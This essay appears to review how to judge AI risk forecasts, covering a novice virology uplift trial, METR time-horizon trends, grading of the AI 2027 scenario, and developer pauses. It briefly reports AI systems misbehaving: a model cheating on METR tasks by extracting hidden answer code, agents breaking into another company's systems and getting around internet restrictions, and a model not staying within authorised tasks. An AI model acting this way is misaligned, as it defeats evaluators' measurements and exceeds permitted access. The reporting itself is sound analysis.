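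The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of the 153 novices to use language models as well as the internet and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in four-hour sessions on laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

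The main measure of success was completing all three core tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) did so, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that if language models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

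The researchers also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Participants' progress through the tasks also suggested modest help. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the language-model group than in the other group.

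Over the eight weeks, participants with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups found YouTube the most useful resource.

### Forecasts of the trial

The survey that Parry and colleagues describe had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's main result. Their medians were mostly too high:

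| | Success with internet only | Success with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The trial is much stronger evidence against the success rates that forecasters predicted than against the effect they predicted AI would have. They predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, a 2.25-fold increase, which lies inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. They clearly overestimated how well novices would do, but they could still be right that language models roughly double a novice's chance of success.

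Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters took another, in which they learned the results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also estimated how their forecasts would change if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 5% without, their median forecast of an outbreak would be 0.7%, about twice the original figure. It makes sense that a fivefold rise in success would not produce a fivefold rise in risk, because laboratory skill is only part of what an attacker would need. For example, participants in Hong and colleagues' trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

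These conditional forecasts are useful because a repeat of the trial could meet their conditions within a year or two. Researchers could then check whether the forecasters revised their estimates as they had said they would. This would test the forecasters' consistency, but not whether 0.7% was the right estimate of the risk.

### Newer models and more skilled users

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that leading AI could do. They tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much better ones.

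A later analysis suggests that this matters. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to find where people had gone wrong in one of the core tasks. Participants first chose materials and a method, which they could do at a computer, and then worked by hand. The original data suggested that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so lack of manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

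But many of the 56 participants had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

If better advice had got all 60 people past the first step, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since people who recognised good advice may also have been better at the manual work. The task was also only one of three that participants had to complete. Still, the analysis weakens the argument that AI cannot help because laboratory skill comes only with practice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge”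 Barrier*, add that relying on inexperience for protection is unwise because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

Another trial found a large effect, but it tested only computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered. Language models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices were not using them well. Since the tasks involved no laboratory work, this result is compatible with a small effect in Hong and colleagues' trial.

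Novices may also be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The Hindustan Times reports that in Anthropic's own tests, biologists with doctorates worked much faster with its models and wrote better plans for complex experiments, but that every plan contained a critical error. The tests covered only written plans, so they could not show whether the biologists would have noticed and corrected the errors in a laboratory.

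Active Site has scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. The forecasters who knew the 2025 result expected 7% of people with language models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If success without language models stayed at 5%, researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. They would need only about 50 in each group to detect a rise to 25%. Another trial with 150 people could therefore detect a large rise, but could not reliably detect the small one that forecasters expect.

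### What ten years without an epidemic would show

It might seem simpler to wait and see whether an epidemic happens. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, and each expects the risk to stay constant. The probabilities of ten years without a human-caused epidemic are

0.997¹⁰ ≈ 97% and 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 86%.

Ten quiet years would favour the lower forecast by only 97 to 86, or 1.13 to 1. Someone who first thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would still give the higher one a 47% chance. Favouring the lower forecast by 10 to 1 would take about 190 quiet years, and AI, medicine and laboratory safety would all have changed long before then.

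A single year with an epidemic would favour the higher forecast by 5 to 1 (1.5 to 0.3), outweighing the evidence from more than 130 years without one. But researchers would first have to establish that people had caused the epidemic. The later survey counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, so even a confirmed case might be unrelated to AI.

### When safeguards change the condition

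Companies and governments have acted to reduce the risk since the forecasts were made. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a report in *Science* listed by Homeland Security Newswire. The Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money, partly to prevent AI from helping anyone build biological weapons.

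These measures make the 1.5% harder to check. The experts who gave it had to guess about safeguards, and anyone who had expected weak ones could now say that the forecast no longer applied. If the safeguards work as well as the experts thought, the risk might be close to 0.4% a year. The chance of ten years without such an event would then be about 96%, compared with 97% at the baseline of 0.3%. We could not tell from that record whether safeguards had prevented a serious danger or AI had never added much to the risk.

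The measures also don't fully match the conditions for the 0.4% forecast. Some developers still publish the parameters of powerful models, and rules in one country are weaker protection than screening in every major economy would be.

Researchers can measure how well the safeguards work without waiting for an epidemic, by recording how often skilled testers get a model to give dangerous help and how often DNA suppliers stop test orders that they ought to refuse. In one such study, described by the Hindustan Times, a Microsoft team used software to design 76,000 altered DNA sequences and showed that they could get past suppliers' screening. The team was warned that making the sequences might look like developing a weapon and did not make any, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

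Repeated laboratory trials would measure what novices could do if the safeguards failed. A METR post (2026) by a senior author on Hong and colleagues' trial recommends running them about twice a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, but the author considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Trials without safety classifiers estimate the danger that safeguards have to contain, so they would remain informative after companies had strengthened those safeguards. However, neither these trials nor tests of safeguards would measure how many people want to cause an epidemic.

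### Acting before a trial shows danger

A precautionary threshold is a level of ability at which a developer adds safeguards before anyone has shown that the ability causes harm. The METR post supports this approach because building good safeguards and running trials can each take months, while a company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out during the 2025 trial. A company that waited for a trial to show danger would already have released the dangerous model, and might have no safeguards ready.

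The possible benefit is large even if the forecasts are poor. The experts thought that safeguards could reduce the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. If each epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the minimum that the study counted, the safeguards would save an average of 850 lives a year. They would still save an average of 85 lives a year if the experts had overestimated the effect tenfold.

Critics can reply that little evidence supports the numbers behind such thresholds. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) judged the research available before these trials to be early, often speculative, and limited in its methods. Newer studies provide better evidence of what AI can do, but converting that evidence into a risk still depends on judgement. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model, based on past cases and expert estimates, of the annual risk of an epidemic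 caused by a lone terrorist. It concludes that this risk might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI increased the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also gave significant help in a study of planning an attack. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a slightly smaller increase, from 0.3% to 0.7%, if novices' success at laboratory tasks rose by 20 points. The two estimates concern different groups and causes of epidemics, and no outcome data exist to show which conversion is more accurate.

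The forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on the virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Because these errors run in opposite directions, they do not show whether the estimates should be raised or lowered overall. A regulator who raised every forecast because of the first error would have made the second one worse.

Acting too early is also a problem, because overcautious safeguards lead models to refuse legitimate questions from scientists. But a company that controls access to its model can relax the safeguards if later trials are reassuring, or tighten them if they are not. It can therefore reasonably respond to a high score on the virology test by adding safeguards and paying for a laboratory trial, even if the 1.5% figure is wrong. A developer that publishes its model's parameters cannot withdraw downloaded copies, so it has more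 reason to wait for the trial before release.

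## Extrapolating AI capability trends

Laboratory trials can test only existing models, so anyone preparing safeguards for models two years away has to extrapolate from what earlier models could do. The best-known trend of this kind comes from the testing organisation METR, which measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

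### How METR computes a time horizon

METR has skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. The average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates the length. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to task length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, meaning the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, gives METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a k of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one. The horizon describes how hard the tasks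 are for people, not how long the model works on them.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles in a constant time T, so that after d days

h(d) = h(0) × 2^(d/T).

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated 50% horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (released by Anthropic in November 2025). METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5 was 137 minutes, and the increase came from revisions to the tasks, not from changes to the model. Later measurements were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%.

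The estimates of how long tasks take people are a weak point, because METR treats each average as exact and ignores failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to account for both problems. Counting people's failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate.

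An error that grew with task length would change the slope of the trend line. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest workers, it would underestimate how long those tasks take most skilled people, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

### The ceiling reached in 2026

To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By the spring of 2026 it had too few of these, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

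Cheating also made horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) reported in June that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, so the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used only five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

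METR has since extended its measurements to much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

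### Two years ahead from 320 minutes

Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes is 5.33 hours. Two years is 730 days, so with a doubling time of 89 days the horizon in November 2027 would be

5.33 × 2^(730/89) ≈ 1,570 hours.

METR's January release also gives longer doubling times, which come from fitting the line to more of the past:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2027 | Date when the horizon reaches 167 hours, about a month of full-time work |
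|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1,570 hours | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 250 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 70 hours | July 2028 |

The forecast for November 2027 is about nine months of full-time work if the trend line starts in 2024, and less than two weeks if it starts in 2019. This 22-fold difference is much larger than the 2.3-fold error that might affect the horizons themselves. Over two years, even an error of up to 10% either way in the middle doubling time of 131 days would move the forecast to anywhere between 180 and 390 hours.

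Forecasters can't choose which years to include on statistical grounds alone. A long window smooths out chance variation but covers years when developers trained models quite differently, while a short one reflects current methods but lets a few unusually good models skew the trend. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, 134 days after Opus 4.5, is a rough test of the three doubling times. They implied horizons of 15, 11 and 9 hours by that date. METR measured at least 16 hours, which best fits the shortest doubling time. But this is a single model near the limit of what METR could measure, and it was above Anthropic's own long-run trend.

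### From longer tasks to greater risk

A long horizon on tests is dangerous only if it carries over to real work, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it mostly does not. METR's chart gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours. On work that AI companies' own staff give to AI, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Some gap is expected because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast. But Naam finds that estimates based on METR's trend are now 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

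OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows faster improvement on harder tasks. From March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

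We can roughly fit METR's type of curve to these rates if we treat the two groups as tasks of three and six hours. The 50% horizon then rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 17. Two groups of tasks provide little data for fitting a curve, especially at lengths of a few minutes. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam could be right about reliability and the trend's defenders right about growth, because models may be completing much longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

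The success rate that matters depends on which danger is being forecast. A criminal who can try a hundred times may find a model useful even if it usually fails, while a company that lets AI run its research without supervision needs a model that rarely fails.

Forecasters worry most that AI will speed up AI research itself and leave people less time to find and correct faults. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80%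 of the current acceleration.

This estimate also depends on the choice of data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses, and 1.4 when METR included all developers' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

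Outsiders can't easily resolve this disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

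A forecast of research speed bears mainly on the first premise in Carlsmith's chain, so even a correct one does not predict harm. To connect research speed to harm, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that companies are not on track to align an AI system that can do their research for them. That may be true, but the evidence has to come from safety research because no capability trend measures progress on alignment.

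### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, turned trends like these into a scenario with specific dates. In it, AI automates coding and then AI research, and far surpasses people by the end of 2027. Not all of its authors expected events to move so fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them explains that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year for an explosion in AI's abilities, but that his median had moved to 2028 and other members of the team had later medians. The co-author suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

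The authors grade the scenario by comparing its pace with that of real events. If events move at 75% of the scenario's pace, a change that it placed nine months after publication takes 12 months. For example, a commenter under tdo's post read the scenario's line for the 80% time horizon as reaching four hours at the end of 2025, about nine months after publication. Mythos Preview reached four hours in April 2026, after about 12 months, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

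In August 2025, the commenter took the best 80% horizon at the time, 25 minutes, as strong evidence against the scenario's model. As the commenter expected, no AI system reached four hours that year, but one did only a few months later. When a trend is steep, a forecast that seems to have clearly failed may be off by only a short time.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that overall AI progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from an earlier estimate of about 65%. The range reflects different choices about which quantities to count and how to combine them. They calculated that a pace of 75% would lead to the full automation of coding in mid-2027. Kokotajlo thought that a pace of 60% would delay it until early 2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged that the speed-up in AI progress due to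 AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

These grades are not a consistent series. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that the uplift from AI was, by the authors' own estimate, only 17% of what they had predicted. A reply from the *AI 2027* side pointed out that AI companies' revenue, earlier put at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it. In November, AI's effect on research was ahead of the scenario, even though uplift had earlier been one of its worst predictions. The two measures differ, since making programmers faster does not speed up all AI progress by the same amount, but a change this large shows how uncertain both are. Naam claimed in the same month that the scenario's task lengths were more than a hundred times too high for real work.

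Authors who grade their own forecasts can also influence the result by choosing what to count. For the August grade, they removed older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and split one estimate of uplift into two. Their largest error was on public attention to AI, and they wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure of it. Each decision is defensible, and they published their figures in a spreadsheet and admitted some clear misses, such as the scenario's prediction that China would have consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026. But if they had fixed the measures and weights in April 2025, readers would not have to trust these later judgements. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions compare the predictions of influential AI models with outcomes, as happens in climate modelling.

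### How the AI Futures model combines its evidence

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and several of his co-authors work, has replaced the forecasting model behind the scenario. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before that point. The milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI system so good that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

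The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. At first it used only time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, which required choosing the horizon such a system would have. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

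If the 80% horizon starts at one hour and grows at a constant rate, and a working year has 2,000 hours, Kokotajlo's old figures put the milestone 69 months away and his new ones put it 44 months away. The full model also includes other changes in the rate of progress, and his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August, the authors added two more methods because they doubted that any particular horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. If u is today's uplift, u* is the uplift at the milestone and T is the doubling time of the excess, the wait is

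T × log₂[(u* − 1) / (u − 1)].

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months. These give a wait of 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. The authors also derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which would shorten the wait to 15 months. But Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value for today. With that value and his other figures unchanged, the wait is 44 months, ending in spring 2030.

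The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The authors extend this relation to the revenue they expect when an Automated Coder arrives. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to its customers.

Each method produces a probability for every date, and each author takes a weighted average of the three, with most weight on uplift. For example, if horizons gave 30% for some date with a weight of 0.2, uplift gave 50% with a weight of 0.6, and revenue gave 40% with a weight of 0.2, the combined probability would be 44%.

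The three methods gave similar dates, which made the authors somewhat more confident, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three extrapolate the same recent improvement in AI and the same people chose the thresholds. The AI Futures Project says its authors tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, except for Lifland, who first saw the results of a simpler uplift model. It acknowledges that the authors may still have been biased towards their existing views.

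Less than three months later, the model did badly on a short-run prediction. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the probability of a speed-up at least this large had been less than 4%.

The authors responded by keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The date is later if the futures must also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and all the authors now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody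 deliberately slows development by much.

Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence when the model is sound. Here it relies on a small set of futures that were unlikely under the model, and the authors have not established why the model was wrong. It also relies on METR's central estimate. If the speed-up is closer to the 1.4 that METR found for all developers, and AI explains only part of that, the dates should move much less. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

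### When developers slow down

Developers paused their own work several times in 2026. In August, after its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported the same month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

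In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November.

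A two-week pause barely affects a two-year extrapolation. With a doubling time of 89 days, it makes the time horizon about 10% shorter on any later date. Withholding a finished model could distort the trend more, because METR's chart uses release dates. If a company keeps a finished model private for three months, the public horizon will be about half what it would have been, even though research has not slowed. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

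Longer slowdowns are possible. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

A forecaster can estimate how likely a deliberate slowdown is or assume that there will be none. The AI Futures Project used to be unclear about which it was doing. Its documents implied that its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of its authors had been assuming the opposite. In August it decided to make all its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible. This suits authors who are calling for a pause, because their forecast won't be proved wrong if people listen. However, they can also use the condition to excuse a wrong forecast if progress is slow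 for some other reason.

Suppose that no superhuman AI researcher exists at the end of 2027 and that the leading companies paused for four months during the year. A supporter of the forecast could say that its condition had not been met, and a critic could say that four months made no difference. To prevent this dispute, the forecaster can state in advance how long a pause must be to cancel the forecast. For shorter pauses, the forecaster could extend the deadline by the length of the pause. This adjustment is only approximate, because researchers may keep improving algorithms while training is on hold. If the forecaster publishes the model behind the forecast, others could also rerun it with the computing power that companies actually used, as climate scientists do with emissions.

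Scoring the forecast only when nobody slows down creates another problem. Imagine that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that without a slowdown a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the deadline in 80% of fast cases and 20% of slow ones. The correct forecast if nobody slows development, whatever the circumstances, is 50%. But fast progress is frightening, so suppose that companies slow down in three-quarters of the fast cases and only a quarter of the slow ones. Of the cases that remain for scoring, only a quarter are fast, and the AI researcher arrives on time in

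0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 35%.

A perfect forecaster would appear to have exaggerated, because people acted in the cases that would have proved the forecast right.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by predicting events that are due before a slowdown is likely. The forecast of a less than 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up was a good test because it covered the following three months, and METR's report provided an answer, though a disputed one. Forecasters can also publish a separate probability of a slowdown, which anyone can score whether or not the slowdown happens.

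### The Lucas critique

A forecast that sets a condition can still fail, because the rest of the model may not work when conditions change. The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas made in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), is that a relation fitted under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. For example, economists had found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some concluded that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting permanently higher inflation. But workers and firms would learn to expect the inflation and take it into account in their wages and prices, so the gain in employment would disappear.

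Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power have real predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware and large investments, and because models have improved in a regular way with more training. The Lucas critique applies more to the investments than to the effect of training. A new law could quickly change the decisions behind the growth in spending on chips, but it would probably have little effect on the relation between the computing power used to train a model and the model's skill at predicting text, which is partly an engineering fact.

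Past data can't show how much a limit on training compute would slow AI progress, because they come from years when no such limit existed. Suppose the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 15 points a year, nine of them from growth in training compute. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so the horizon doubles every four months. If a government then stops the growth in training compute, subtracting those nine points leaves six a year and a doubling time of ten months. But researchers also use large amounts of computing power to test new algorithms. If the limit makes that research less productive, progress might fall to four points a year and the doubling time rise to 15 months. Or companies might move staff and money from larger training runs into better algorithms, which could bring progress back up to 12 points a year and the doubling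 time down to five months.

No government has yet run this experiment, but the relation between computing power and progress has already changed without one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. The cause seems to be a change in how Anthropic does research rather than a new policy. Someone who had fitted the company's progress to its training compute before October 2025, and knew exactly how much it would use over the next year, would have predicted only about half the progress that METR found, so a forecast can fail even when its figures for computing power are right.

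Lucas's remedy was to model how people make decisions instead of extrapolating the results of those decisions. The AI Futures Project took a step in this direction in August by simulating the leading developer's training runs, partly to estimate the effects of policies that reduce the available computing power. The model still relies on an assumption about what researchers would do with less computing power.

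### Moore's law as a target

People's responses can also keep a trend going, as the chip industry's did with Moore's law. Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling about every year, and in 1975 he changed the expected doubling time to two years. The industry's roadmaps gave suppliers a timetable, so firms making equipment for the next generation of chips knew when their customers would want it.

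Moore's law held steady while the research effort behind it grew. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Anyone who extrapolated Moore's law was therefore also assuming, perhaps without realising it, that firms would keep increasing their research to meet the target. With a constant number of researchers, progress would probably have slowed. The forecast's long success is evidence about the industry's determination as well as about the technology.

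AI companies also set targets. OpenAI, for example, aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and can hire staff and buy chips to meet that date. If it succeeds on time, forecasters who predicted that date will deserve less credit than if nobody had been working towards it.

A target can also limit the speed of progress. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models, a measure of how poorly they predict text, has changed over time, and has suggested using perplexity to pace AI development. If developers agreed on how fast perplexity could fall and kept to the agreement, forecasts of perplexity would become very accurate. Forecasts of time horizons might not, because OpenAI's measure applies to models before the later stages of training, and developers could still use those stages to make the models better at long tasks.

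## Epidemic projections after policy changed

Epidemiologists have long had to judge projections whose conditions changed after publication, because governments often act on their work within days. Two famous projections that critics later called failures were the 2014 worst case for Ebola from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Imperial College London's March 2020 projection for Covid-19, known as Report 9.

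### Ebola in Liberia and Sierra Leone

*Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, published in September 2014 by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the CDC, projected 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if nobody did more to stop the disease and people did not change their behaviour. The researchers estimated that there were 2.5 real cases for every reported one, which would bring the total to about 1.4 million.

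Their model sorted patients into three groups. A patient in a treatment unit infected 0.02 other people a day, one at home with precautions infected 0.03, and one at home without isolation infected 0.3. Patients stayed infectious for six days, so the three kinds of patient infected 0.12, 0.18 and 1.8 people in total. At first 10% of patients were in treatment units and 8% were at home with precautions. The average patient therefore infected

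0.10 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 1.8 ≈ 1.5

other people, and the epidemic grew. Meltzer and colleagues also ran the model with 25% of patients in treatment units and 45% at home with precautions by late December. The average then falls to about 0.65, and in that scenario the epidemic was almost over by 20 January. Delay was costly. In a similar scenario, the epidemic peaked at 1,335 new cases a day if the extra care began in late September, and at 4,178 if it began a month later.

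Governments and aid organisations built treatment units, handed out home care kits and taught communities how to avoid infection, according to CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015). By 27 December Liberia had reported 8,012 cases. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) gives the no-action projection for that date as 226,000. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, had caused more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths by November 2015, according to *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015).

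The CDC's figure of 226,000 was a scenario projection that assumed Liberia would take no further action. Liberia did a great deal more, so the 28-fold difference between the projection and the outcome doesn't show that the model was wrong by that factor. Meltzer and colleagues had written that their higher figures would become "very unlikely" as countries expanded care.

Other criticisms are fair, including that the projection looked too far ahead. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that it might be better to project only about three months ahead, but their 550,000 figure was for almost five months after their data ended. They estimated that cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Over 145 days, cases would grow about 150-fold if they doubled every 20 days and about 810-fold if they doubled every 15. A small error in the growth rate could therefore have made the projection several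 times too high or too low, even if nobody had acted.

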